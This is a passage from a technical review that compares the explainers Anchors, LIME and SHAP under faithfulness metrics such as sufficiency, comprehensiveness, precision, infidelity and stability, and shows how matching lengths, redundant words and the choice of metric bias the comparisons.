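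Dhaini and colleagues use "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which erase parts of each token's representation according to its score instead of deleting whole tokens. This removes the need to choose k for LIME or SHAP. But if the tokens of an anchor score 1 and all others 0, a nine-token anchor still leads to more erasure than a one-token anchor, so the anchor's size still affects the results.

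A real correction for length would need a floor and a ceiling that depend on k. The floor could be the average score of random k-token sets, and the ceiling the score of the best k-token set. In the earlier example, the one-token anchor scored 0.20 and a random token 0.04. If the best single token scores 0.25, the anchor covers 0.16 of the 0.21 between floor and ceiling, or 76%. The nine-token explanation scored 0.45 against 0.40 for random sets, so if the best nine tokens score 0.50, it covers 50%. A few dozen random sets are enough to estimate the floor. Finding the ceiling for a 50-token review by trying every set takes 50 queries for one token, but about 2.5 billion for nine.

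## Matching precision or coverage and comparing length

Fixing the number of tokens shows which explainer picks better tokens, but not how many tokens each explainer needs. To compare lengths, the evaluator can instead fix the quality that every explanation must reach. Precision is a convenient standard because Anchors already searches for a set with a precision of at least 0.95. For LIME or SHAP, the evaluator adds tokens in ranked order, estimating the precision after each one, until the set reaches 0.95. If the anchor has two tokens and LIME's list needs four, Anchors has given the shorter explanation for the same required precision. Empty anchors need no special rule, since a ranked list can also reach 0.95 with no tokens.

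Comparing the lengths of two explanations is fair only if both pass the same test. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains at least three of ten positive words, and one review contains all ten. Anchors masks each token outside the anchor with probability 1/2, so keeping just one of these words gives a precision of 0.98, and one token is enough to pass. If the test instead masks every token outside the set, passing takes three tokens. A one-token anchor would then be shorter than a three-token list from the second test only because the masking differs.

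Sampling noise can also shorten a ranked list. Suppose the evaluator draws 100 altered copies for each set and accepts the set if at least 95 keep the label. A set with a true precision of 0.93 passes 29% of the time, and the test is repeated each time a token is added to the list. Anchors stops only when its samples give enough statistical confidence, so the ranked list should meet the same condition.

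### A correct ranking can need an extra token

The classifier that accepts either "not" with "bad" or "very" with "good" shows how this design favors subsets. If a review contains each word once, all four have a Shapley value of 1/4 because the rule treats them alike, but their precision depends on which words the evaluator keeps together.

| Words kept | Precision |
|---|---|
| none | 0.44 |
| "not" | 0.63 |
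| "not", "very" | 0.75 |
| "not", "bad" | 1 |
| "not", "very", "bad" | 1 |

Anchors returns one of the two pairs. A ranking that ties all four words can start with any two of them. In two cases out of three, those words come from different pairs and the list needs a third, so its average length is 2.67, compared with 2 for the anchor. With five such pairs, a random order of the ten tied words needs 3.6 tokens on average, while the anchor still has two. The list never needs more than four, because four words from different pairs already have a precision of 0.953. If the threshold is 0.70 instead of 0.95, any two of the four words in the two-pair example pass, and the difference in length disappears.

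The list can need more words than an anchor however ties are broken. Suppose the classifier also accepts "not", "very" and "dull" together, and the review contains all five words. The Shapley values are now 0.28 for "not" and "very", 0.20 for "bad" and "good", and 0.03 for "dull". The top two words belong to different pairs and together have a precision of only 0.875, so the list always needs three words, while an anchor still needs only two.

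The ranking is correct in both examples, because "not" and "very" have the most influence on average. But each is most useful when combined with a word further down the list. Anchors can find that word because it measures precision again after choosing the first one, whereas a ranking stays fixed. The design is therefore biased against rankings, the opposite of the ℓ-index, which took a ranking as the truth and marked down correct anchors.

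The bias disappears for models that add up a separate contribution from each word. Carter and colleagues show that for such models their method, which searches for the smallest sufficient set, returns the words with the largest contributions. Adding words in the order of a correct ranking therefore reaches the threshold with the same words. A difference in length can thus come from errors in the scores or from words that matter only in combination, and we can't tell which from the length alone.

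### Pruning the list

One remedy is to prune the list after it passes. The evaluator tries removing each token in turn and leaves it out if the remaining set still passes. Pruning "not", "very" and "bad" removes "very" and leaves two tokens, the same length as the anchor.

But pruning can hide the quality of the ranking. In the four-word example, every minimal sufficient subset has two words, so pruning leaves two words for any ranking, even a random one. "Not bad, the soup was good" has minimal sufficient subsets of different sizes, so some difference in length between rankings remains after pruning. The table gives the average number of tokens needed to pass.

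| Ranking for the soup review | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values or LIME | 1 | 1 |
| Random order | 2.9 | 1.3 |

The random order needs almost two extra tokens before pruning but only a third of an extra token after pruning. Most of the improvement comes from additional classifier queries that the explainer did not make.

A pruned ranking is therefore a new explainer that uses LIME or SHAP to decide where to start searching. Testing it makes sense if the question is how short an explanation a user could get with LIME's help. To judge LIME's scores, the evaluator also needs the unpruned length and the pruned length of a random ranking. The evaluator also needs to fix the order of removal in advance, because it can change which words remain. If the starting words are "good", "not" and "bad", removing the lowest-scoring words first leaves "good", while trying to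 remove "good" first leaves "not" and "bad".

### Sufficient input subsets on beer reviews

Carter and colleagues compared lengths in this way on beer reviews, without pruning the rankings. Their model was an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, that predicted ratings between 0 and 1 for aroma, appearance and palate. They tested on reviews that the model had not seen in training. For strongly positive predictions, a set of words passed if the prediction stayed at or above 0.85 when they replaced all words outside the set with the average word embedding. For strongly negative predictions, it had to stay at or below 0.45.

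Carter and colleagues' backward selection masks the word whose loss lowers the prediction least, measures the remaining words again, and repeats until every word is masked. It then restores words in reverse order until the prediction passes the threshold. In the four-word example, it might mask "not" first, without lowering the prediction. "Bad" then no longer supports the prediction, so it is masked next, which leaves "very" and "good". The procedure masks every word because the prediction can fall below the threshold and then rise above it again with fewer features. Carter and colleagues show this on an image of a handwritten digit, where stopping at the first fall would have given an unnecessarily large set.

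They also ranked the words by three attribution scores and added words from the top of each ranking until the prediction passed. The first score came from LIME and the second from integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The third, single masking, was the change in the prediction when only that word was masked. The table gives the median share of the text each method needed, with the largest share in brackets.

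| | Aroma | Appearance | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient input subsets | 3.9% (17.3%) | 2.6% (10.6%) | 2.4% (13.7%) |
| Single masking | 5.1% (18.3%) | 3.0% (14.9%) | 2.8% (11.8%) |
| LIME | 7.2% (84.0%) | 3.7% (98.2%) | 3.0% (57.0%) |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% (89.7%) | 3.7% (89.3%) | 3.2% (56.1%) |

The subsets have the lowest median length for all three ratings. LIME needed 85% more text for aroma, but 25% more for palate. The gap is largest in the worst cases, where LIME and integrated gradients sometimes needed more than half of a review, while the subsets were always shorter than a fifth of the review.

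Some of LIME's deficit probably comes from the masking. Carter and colleagues ran LIME with its usual sampling, which deletes words, but tested its list by replacing words with the average embedding, which they had found changes the predictions less than deletion does. Single masking used the same replacement as the test and beat LIME for all three ratings, although it considers only one word at a time. For integrated gradients, they summed absolute values over the coordinates of each word's embedding. A word that counts strongly against a high rating can therefore rank near the top, and keeping it makes 0.85 harder to reach.

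The subsets also had an advantage because the search that produced them optimised the quantity being tested. On a 200-word review, backward selection takes 20,100 queries to the model to find the first subset, compared with 5,000 for LIME by default and about 200 for single masking. Single masking came within half a percentage point of the subsets for appearance and palate with about a hundredth of the queries. Pruning the single-masking lists would have shown how much of the remaining gap came from redundant words.

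### A standard without exceptions

A precision of 0.95 allows one altered copy in twenty to receive a different label. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* allows none, provided the replacements stay within a bounded region around the original embeddings. In the main experiments, the region for each word outside the explanation is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the k most similar words. Software for verifying neural networks then either proves that no replacement in these regions changes the label or returns one that does.

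La Malfa and colleagues ran Anchors on two kinds of small sentiment classifier and checked whether its explanations met this standard. They used 40 film reviews from the SST dataset and 40 posts from a Twitter dataset.

| Model and data | Average precision of anchors | Anchors with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, film reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
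| Convolutional, film reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

The two columns are compatible. A precision of 0.996 means that about four in a thousand random copies lose the label, and a single such failure inside the box rules out a guarantee. The verifier can also use points in the box that match no actual word, so some failures may not correspond to any text a person could write. La Malfa and colleagues note that Anchors was not designed to give guarantees. Their results show how much the two meanings of "sufficient" differ, but they don't show that the reported precision was wrong.

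They can also repair an anchor by keeping all its words and adding as few others as possible until the guarantee holds. The number of added words could measure how far an anchor, or a set of LIME's top words, falls short of the guarantee. The paper gives examples of repairs but no average lengths, and it doesn't compare lengths with LIME or SHAP. A repaired anchor can be longer than the smallest guaranteed set. If the anchor is "fun" and the smallest guaranteed set is "truly" and "excellent", the repaired anchor may need all three words.

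Explanation lengths under this standard depend heavily on how much the replacements may vary. When the region was instead a ball of fixed radius around each embedding, a radius of 0.1 was enough to make the explanation of one ten-word review include all ten words. Because verification takes a lot of computation, the networks had at most about 20,000 parameters and represented each word with only five numbers.

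#### Exact checks on tabular data

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva compared Anchors and LIME on tabular data under an even stricter standard, which required an explanation to guarantee the label for every possible combination of the other features' values. They encoded boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, as logical constraints and used a solver to search for exceptions.

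In one example, a model classifies animals, and Anchors explained its prediction for a pit viper with the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same dataset fits that rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The repaired explanation has six features instead of four: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. The repair procedure tries to drop features outside the anchor first, to keep as much of the anchor as it can, but here it kept only two of the anchor's features, no milk and no fins.

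The main experiment used five datasets on people's income, loans, reoffending and credit. The last two columns of the table give the share of explanations for which the solver found an exception.

| Dataset | Features in anchor | Features in exact minimal explanation | Anchors with exceptions | LIME explanations with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 2.8 | 4.2 | 80.5% | 61.3% |
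| Lending | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Recidivism | 3.3 | 6.0 | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| Compas (reoffending) | 2.2 | 4.4 | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| German credit | 2.2 | 9.0 | 99.7% | 85.3% |

Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner, but the explanations they compared often differed in length. They gave LIME, which needs a target length, the length of an exact minimal explanation, while Anchors chose its own. LIME therefore had about four times as many features as Anchors on the German credit data and about twice as many on Compas. LIME had fewer exceptions on the four datasets where it had clearly more features, and on no others. On Lending, where the lengths nearly matched, Anchors had far fewer exceptions. These results fit the view that Anchors picks better features for avoiding exceptions but stops adding them too early to rule exceptions out entirely. A test of that view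 would give LIME the same number of features as Anchors on every input, or extend both explanations until neither has exceptions.

The solver also checked explanations for redundant features. It found them in 20.6% of LIME's explanations on Compas and 14.6% on German credit, but never in more than 1.7% of Anchors' explanations. This is the extra-token problem again, because cutting a ranking at a fixed length does not remove features that the others make unnecessary.

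In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues checked precision itself, which is closer to what is claimed for Anchors. They translated an anchor, the set of valid inputs and a small neural network with binary weights into a logical formula. By counting the formula's solutions approximately, with an error bound, they estimated how many valid inputs match the anchor and what share of those receive the same label as the original input. They tested Anchors on the Adult, Lending and Recidivism data, once over all valid inputs and once over only those near the original. Anchors' reported precision was fairly accurate on some datasets and rather inaccurate on others.

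A count of this kind gives every valid input equal weight. If Anchors estimates precision on samples that follow the data, common combinations of features count for more, and the two figures can differ even without sampling error. Two explainers' reported precisions are therefore not interchangeable, and an evaluator comparing lengths has to measure the precision of both token sets again on the same altered inputs.

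### Precision at equal coverage

Explainers can also be compared on coverage, the share of inputs to which an explanation applies, instead of length. *Nothing Else Matters*, the 2016 forerunner of Anchors, plotted precision against coverage for LIME and for its own rules, which it also called anchors. It used two tabular datasets, the Adult income data and hospital records that show whether a patient was readmitted within 30 days, later or never. It explained boosted trees and tested the explanations on inputs that had not been used to produce them.

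An anchor covers every input that meets its conditions, so the rule "education no higher than high school" covers everyone with at most a high school education. A linear explanation has no such boundary, so the paper assumed that it covers every input within a chosen distance of the original. Increasing that distance raises LIME's coverage and usually lowers its precision. For anchors, the paper varied the precision threshold. At every level of coverage, a single anchor had higher precision than a single LIME explanation.

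They also showed a simulated user several explanations. They fixed the anchors' threshold at 0.95 and set LIME's distance so that one explanation had an average precision of at least 0.95. As the number of explanations grew, anchors remained more precise than LIME and covered more inputs. Two anchors covered 65% of the income data and 81% of the hospital data.

The paper notes that both datasets suited anchors, because the models behaved simply over much of the input space. It also says that LIME's true curve can't be known without experiments on people. The distance rule is a guess about where a reader would apply a linear explanation, and it did worst on the hospital data, which had more features and therefore less informative distances. LIME could do better under a different rule, such as using the linear model only where its output is well away from the boundary between two labels, however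 far the input is from the original.

The 2018 Anchors paper compared Anchors with LIME again, using the Adult, Lending and Recidivism datasets. Ignatiev and colleagues summarise its finding as Anchors being significantly more accurate. In their own check on the same three datasets, Anchors was more accurate than LIME only on Lending. However, they required explanations to hold without exception rather than with high precision, and they also changed the length of LIME's explanations.

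The distance rule works poorly on text. "The soup was good" shares three of its four words with "The soup was cold", which should get the opposite label, and none with "Lovely staff, great meal", which should get the same label. A linear explanation built on "good" also has no weights for "lovely" or "great", so it can't distinguish "Lovely staff, great meal" from a review with no opinion. An anchor's coverage is at least well defined on a corpus, where Lopardo and colleagues count the documents that contain the anchor's words, but it could be close to zero for rare words.

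The evaluator could instead measure coverage on altered copies of a single review. If a review has ten distinct words and each is kept with probability 1/2, a three-word anchor covers 12.5% of the copies. If LIME is counted as covering every copy with at most three words missing, its coverage is similar, at 17.2%. But the copies LIME covers are missing only 2.6 words on average, compared with 3.5 for the anchor's. The label is usually more stable on copies closer to the original, so this distance rule would now tend to favor LIME.

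## How the choice of metric favours one kind of output

After matching two explanations on token count or precision, the evaluator still has to choose a metric to compare them. Some metrics take a set of tokens, some need a ranking of the tokens, and some need a score for every token. Most also resemble what one of the explainers already optimises, which can bias the result in that explainer's favour.

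### Five metrics and the objectives they resemble

Write f(x) for the model's confidence in its predicted label on the full text, and R for the tokens in the explanation. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, defined the two scores used in the comparisons so far:

sufficiency score = f(x) − f(R alone)

comprehensiveness score = f(x) − f(x without R)

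Comprehensiveness and sufficiency need only a set of tokens, so an evaluator can apply them to an anchor without converting it. For explainers that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues took the top k tokens, where k was the average length of the passages that people had marked as evidence in that dataset. They also averaged each metric over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. This averaged version needs a ranking of the tokens, which an anchor doesn't provide.

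The area under a deletion curve needs an order of the whole input. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, computed it for images by setting pixels to zero from the most important to the least and recording the model's confidence after each step. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) gives a plain reading of the result: an area of 0.27 for a picture of an albatross means that about 27% of the pixels have to go before the model no longer recognises the bird. For a text of L tokens, the area is roughly the mean height of the curve:

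deletion area = average of f(x without the top l tokens) over l = 0, 1, …, L

The comprehensiveness score averaged over the same steps is f(x) minus this area. The two metrics therefore always rank explanations of the same prediction in the same order, so reporting both adds no independent evidence.

Infidelity tests the sizes of the scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined it for any random change to the input. For text, if D is a random set of tokens to remove, it becomes

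infidelity = average of [ (sum of the scores of the tokens in D) − (f(x) − f(x without D)) ]²

Lower infidelity is better, because scores with low infidelity predict how far the model's confidence falls when a group of tokens is removed. The fifth metric, precision, needs only a set of tokens and the predicted labels.

| Metric | What it needs | Explainer with a similar objective |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency score | A set | Sufficient input subsets |
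| Comprehensiveness score | A set | FRED |
| Deletion area | An order of all tokens | FRED, if it searched at every size |
| Infidelity | A score for every token, on the model's scale | LIME, SHAP |
| Precision | A set | Anchors |

LIME's objective is close to infidelity because it also minimises the squared error of a linear prediction on copies with words missing. The main differences are that LIME's linear model need not match the original prediction exactly and that LIME gives more weight to nearly complete copies. Yeh and colleagues proved that the explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on how the evaluator draws D. If the evaluator uses Kernel SHAP's weights, which force the scores to add up to the drop from removing everything, the best possible scores are the Shapley values. SHAP therefore does best under those weights, apart from its sampling error. If D is always a single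 token, the best score for each token is the drop from removing it alone, which is how occlusion scores tokens.

The sufficiency score is a harder test than precision, so it does not favor Anchors in the same way. In the review with ten positive words, of which the classifier requires three, a single word was a valid anchor. When only that word is kept, the classifier labels the review negative, so the anchor's sufficiency score is 1, the worst value. Its comprehensiveness score is 0, also the worst, because nine positive words remain when it is removed. Carter and colleagues' sufficient input subsets would each contain three words and get a perfect sufficiency score, because their search masks everything outside the subset, as the metric does.

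### Redundant words and comprehensiveness

The metrics differ more on the review "Not bad, the soup was good". The classifier returns 1 if a review contains "good" or both "not" and "bad", and 0 otherwise.

| Words selected | Precision | Sufficiency score | Comprehensiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "not", "bad" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "good", "not" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "not" | 3/4 | 1 | 0 |

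The first two rows are the review's minimal sufficient subsets. Both have the best possible sufficiency score and the worst comprehensiveness score for this classifier, because removing either subset leaves the other to carry the prediction. The pair "good" and "not" isn't minimal, since "good" is enough without "not", but its comprehensiveness score is 1 because removing it blocks both routes to a positive label. At k = 2, LIME or SHAP gives either this pair or "good" and "bad", depending on how the tie between "not" and "bad" is broken, and both pairs score the same. So the top-2 set beats a minimal sufficient subset of the same size by the largest possible margin on comprehensiveness.

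With a rule like this one, where adding words never makes a sufficient set insufficient, a set has a comprehensiveness score of 1 only if it contains at least one word from every minimal sufficient subset. A single anchor therefore scores 1 only if it shares a word with every other minimal sufficient subset. Under the stricter rule that requires "good" together with "not" or "bad", the subsets are "good" with "not" and "good" with "bad", and either one scores 1 because both contain "good". The anchors are equally correct under both rules, and only the redundancy in the text differs.

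If a set has passed the sufficiency test, a comprehensiveness score near 0 shows that the rest of the text also supports the label, not that the explainer chose badly. Carter and colleagues' full procedure is less prone to this problem than Anchors because it doesn't stop at one subset. On the soup review, it would collect all three words, and removing them together changes the label.

Deletion curves also penalise redundancy, though less abruptly. If the evaluator removes "good" first and then "not", the output falls to 0 at the second removal, and the mean height over the curve's seven points is 2/7, or 0.29. If the anchor is "good" and the evaluator removes the other five words in random order, the output falls at the third removal on average, and the mean height is 0.43. Removing "not" and "bad" first and the rest at random gives a mean height of 0.64.

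Infidelity depends on how the evaluator turns an anchor into scores and how many words the evaluator removes at once. The next table shows the infidelity for the soup review, first when each of the three relevant words is removed with probability 1/2, then when exactly one of them is removed.

| Scores for "good", "not", "bad" | Random sets removed | One word removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
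| Anchor "good": 1, 0, 0 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| "not" with "bad": 0, 1, 1 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| The same, sharing one point: 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| No word matters: 0, 0, 0 | 0.38 | 0 |

When the metric removes one word at a time, the explanation that scores every word 0 does best, because no single removal changes the label. When it removes random sets of words, the Shapley values come close to 0.078, the lowest infidelity that any three scores can reach. On that second test, the subset "not" and "bad" does worse than the all-zero explanation if each word scores 1, but better if the two words split one point. Anchors does not provide either set of scores.

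### Three metrics, three winners

These reversals can occur even when all the explanations are scores for the same features, cut to the same size. Shanklin and colleagues prove that a different explanation can then come out best under each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Their model has four features, each present or absent, and its confidence never falls when a feature is added, so none of them works like a negation. On a probability scale, the confidence is 1 with all four present, and removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05 respectively.

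| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency score | Comprehensiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1, 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2, 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3, 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation in the table scores best on one metric. Infidelity removes one feature at a time here, so the first explanation predicts every drop in confidence exactly. But with only features 1 and 2, the model's confidence is just 0.05, which gives that explanation the worst sufficiency score. The third explanation has a high comprehensiveness score because removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2, and therefore the same low confidence.

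The proof shows that reversals are possible, but not how often they occur with trained models. Some evidence suggests that they are not rare. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have led to incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful. Dhaini and colleagues compared eight methods on film reviews and found that different methods did best on faithfulness, simplicity and agreement with human-marked words. That disagreement is less surprising, because these are meant to be different properties.

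Shanklin and colleagues describe every such test by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response of the model counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. They rewrite eight published metrics in this form. Comprehensiveness uses one altered text, the original without R, and a fall in confidence counts in the explanation's favor. The averaged version applies the same rule to many altered texts. Sufficiency uses the text reduced to R, and high confidence counts in favor. Precision isn't among the eight but fits the scheme. It uses randomly altered copies that keep R, an unchanged label counts in favor, and the evaluator averages the results.

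In their view, the metrics disagree because the usual explanation formats leave open what is being claimed about the model, not because some metrics measure faithfulness badly. An explanation is faithful if what readers take it to mean about the model is true. Readers can take a list of words to mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to support it. They can read token scores as predicted changes in confidence, a ranking or a selection. Anchors defines its list as words that are enough to support the prediction. A low comprehensiveness score for an anchor therefore refutes a claim nobody had made, that the prediction depends on those words, although a user who wanted to know what the prediction depends on would still be right to care about the score.

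### Which reasons belong in a credit denial

If the metrics test different claims, something other than the metrics has to justify the choice between them. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this justification should come from the setting, which includes the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and its purpose. Their example is the American credit-denial notice. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure in which a variant of Shapley values divides the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among factors such as credit history. The notice then names the k factors with the largest shares.

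Two facts about the setting favor a reference profile near the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and one example in the official guidance compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, but its published illustration uses a much stronger one, at the favorable 75th percentile of every variable.

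The setting is less helpful when factors act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 each to the short history and the high credit use, so a notice limited to two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the credit-use figure in the applicant's file is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

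Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, measured here in log-odds with removed factors set to the reference, choose different notices.

| Factors named | Sum of Shapley shares | Fall if both are corrected | Rise from these two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Credit use, late payments | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Credit history, credit use | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The notice listing credit use and late payments scores best on comprehensiveness, which corresponds to the third column, while the notice based on Shapley shares scores best on sufficiency, which corresponds to the last column. The first notice is more useful to an applicant who wants to repair the application. But Shanklin and colleagues point out that ranking factors by their individual effects fails in the opposite case, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. Correcting one of two bad factors leaves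 the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit, just as no single word matters in the soup review. They conclude that a lender using the Shapley ranking has to justify it, and they don't offer a replacement rule.

This limits their approach for someone comparing LIME with Anchors. The approach can rule out a metric that tests the wrong claim, but even a setting as heavily regulated as consumer credit leaves one of the main choices open. Most benchmark papers have no setting.

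### Ranking the metrics by reliability

Other researchers look for the metric that works best in general. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan et al., 2022) proposed judging metrics by their diagnosticity, the probability that a metric rates the more faithful of two explanations higher. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the less faithful explanation is in practice a random one. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends the idea to explanations written in ordinary language, using edited models.

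*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports an average diagnosticity of 0.394 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.349 for normalised sufficiency, and 0.529 and 0.462 for their "soft" versions. Random guessing would score 0.5 if there were no ties, so three of the four values are below chance unless ties explain the shortfall. The metrics also ranked the explainers differently, and their diagnosticity varied more between tasks than between explainers.

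Diagnosticity can expose a metric that fails to tell a sensible explanation from noise. It can't show whether a top-2 set or an anchor is more faithful, because someone has to decide that before measuring diagnosticity. The soup review has 15 possible pairs of words. If "good" and "not" count as the faithful explanation, that pair ranks above 13 of the 15 pairs on comprehensiveness and above 9 on sufficiency, so comprehensiveness is the more diagnostic metric. If "not" and "bad" count as the faithful explanation, that pair still ranks above 9 pairs on sufficiency, but above none on comprehensiveness. An evaluator who validates metrics on attribution scores will therefore tend to keep the metrics that suit attribution scores. Shanklin and colleagues make a similar but more general point that knowing how reliably a metric measures a requirement doesn't establish that the requirement is the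 right one.

### Optimising the metric directly

A high score on a metric is weaker evidence that an explainer is good if the explainer was built to maximise that metric. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) point out that an explainer can search directly for the explanation with the best comprehensiveness or sufficiency score, because it has access to the text and model used to compute these scores. They ask why anyone would use LIME instead of this search if the score represents quality.

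They built such an explainer, called E*. It ranks the words from the most important down, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. It scores a ranking by comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, each averaged over every possible number of top-ranked words. They tested E* on a RoBERTa model that classifies film-review sentences averaging 19 words.

| | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Share of words removed before the label changes |
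|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72.3% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36.1% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28.1% |
| E* | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.2% |

E* took 4.4 seconds per explanation, compared with 4.8 for LIME. A version of E* that kept only one partial order took 0.4 seconds and still beat LIME on the combined score.

Zhou and Shah checked whether E* exploits quirks of the formula or finds words that matter only in one odd fragment of the text, and found little sign of either. Both are risks under Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise it. E* came first even in the last column of the table, which was not part of the search objective. When Zhou and Shah added noise to the word order, E*'s scores fell slightly faster than those of the other explainers but stayed ahead on the metrics it had led.

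That evidence is weaker than it looks, because nearly all the extra metrics also remove words in order and record what the model does. The test with planted words is more independent, since the evaluator knows the right answer and the explainer can't search for it. E*'s advantage mostly disappears on that test. E* and LIME both found every planted single word. When whole sentences signalled the label and appeared in only one class, E* recovered 92% of their words and LIME 84%. When both classes had planted sentences, E* recovered 67% and LIME 72%. Zhou and Shah attribute E*'s lead in the one-class case to a match between that setup and the way the two metrics work.

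One of their metrics failed. It measures whether confidence rises steadily as words are restored in order from least to most important, and random orders scored best (0.599) while LIME scored worst (0.342). They attribute this to a flaw in the metric. A diagnosticity test would catch this sort of failure without any knowledge of the setting.

Anyone can also turn an explainer into a metric that scores explanations by how close they are to its output, and that explainer then automatically gets the best score. The ℓ-index is close to being such a metric for LIME, so LIME's scores on it should be read with caution, as should FRED's comprehensiveness scores.

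Researchers still support new methods this way. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the areas under insertion and deletion curves for images and scores methods by the insertion area minus the deletion area, although it also tests robustness to noise. In *CID*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025) rank the features of tabular data by how much their values differ between altered inputs that change the label and altered inputs that don't. They call their explanations more faithful than those of SHAP and LIME based on comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. Their method doesn't optimise either score directly, but it is designed to find features whose alteration changes the label, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures.

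When Anchors is compared with LIME or SHAP, the most informative results are therefore those in which the explainer favoured by the metric loses. If LIME's top three words had a higher precision than a three-word anchor on the same altered copies, that would be strong evidence against the anchor search, whereas a higher precision for the anchor would be expected. E* gives an approximate ceiling on the scores, which is useful even to people who don't want to use its explanations. On the film sentences, LIME's comprehensiveness was 89% of the way from that of a random order to that of E*, and SHAP's was 75%. The true ceiling may be higher, since the search is approximate and optimised both scores together.

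### Stability scores rise with size

Evaluators also compare explainers on stability, usually by running each one twice on the same text and computing the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of tokens it returns. This measure favors large sets even when the explainers pick tokens at random. The table gives the expected similarity of two random subsets of a 100-token text.

| Tokens in each subset | Expected Jaccard similarity |
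|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.33 |
| 90 | 0.82 |

Two random 50-token subsets of a 100-token text share 25 tokens on average, out of about 75 distinct tokens, while two random two-token subsets usually share none. A stability of 0.33 is therefore no better than chance for an explainer that returns half the text, but far above chance for one that returns two-token anchors.

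Subtracting the chance level from a similarity score, then dividing by 1 minus the chance level, corrects for similarity that arises by chance. Suppose LIME's top 50 tokens have a similarity of 0.50 between runs, and two-token anchors have 0.40. After the correction, LIME has 0.25 and Anchors has 0.39.

Even after the correction, changing one token lowers the similarity more for short explanations than for long ones. Two ten-token sets that differ in one token have a similarity of 9/11, or 0.82, while two two-token sets that differ in one token have a similarity of 1/3. A threshold can widen this gap. DeYoung and colleagues use the same ratio to compare an explanation with a human-marked passage, and count a match only above 0.5. Two ten-token sets pass if they share seven tokens, but two two-token sets have to be identical. Anchors can also vary in length between runs. If one run returns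 "good" and the next returns "good" and "great", the similarity is only 0.5, although the second set contains the first. Cutting LIME's list to the anchor's size in each run exposes both explainers to the same effects.

Even a corrected stability score isn't enough on its own to evaluate an explainer. Yeh and colleagues observe that a constant explanation is the least sensitive to small changes in the input. An explainer that returned the first two words of every review would have a Jaccard similarity of 1 between runs without ever querying the model.

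## Token removal, search settings and the choice of documents

LIME, SHAP and Anchors all query the classifier on texts with tokens removed, and so do most of the metrics that score their explanations. Both the explainer and the metric therefore need a removal operator, which is a rule for deleting a token, masking it or replacing it with another word. An explainer has an advantage if the metric uses the same operator, because its search has already tested the classifier on that kind of text. Single masking probably had this advantage on the beer reviews.

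### Four ways to remove a word

LIME deletes every occurrence of a word together, while Anchors by default replaces individual occurrences with "UNK", which is why a repeated word can drop out of an anchor. Lopardo and colleagues point out that this replacement is equivalent to deletion for a classifier that only weights known words, because "UNK" is not in its vocabulary. A model like RoBERTa processes "UNK" as part of the text, so the placeholder may affect the output.

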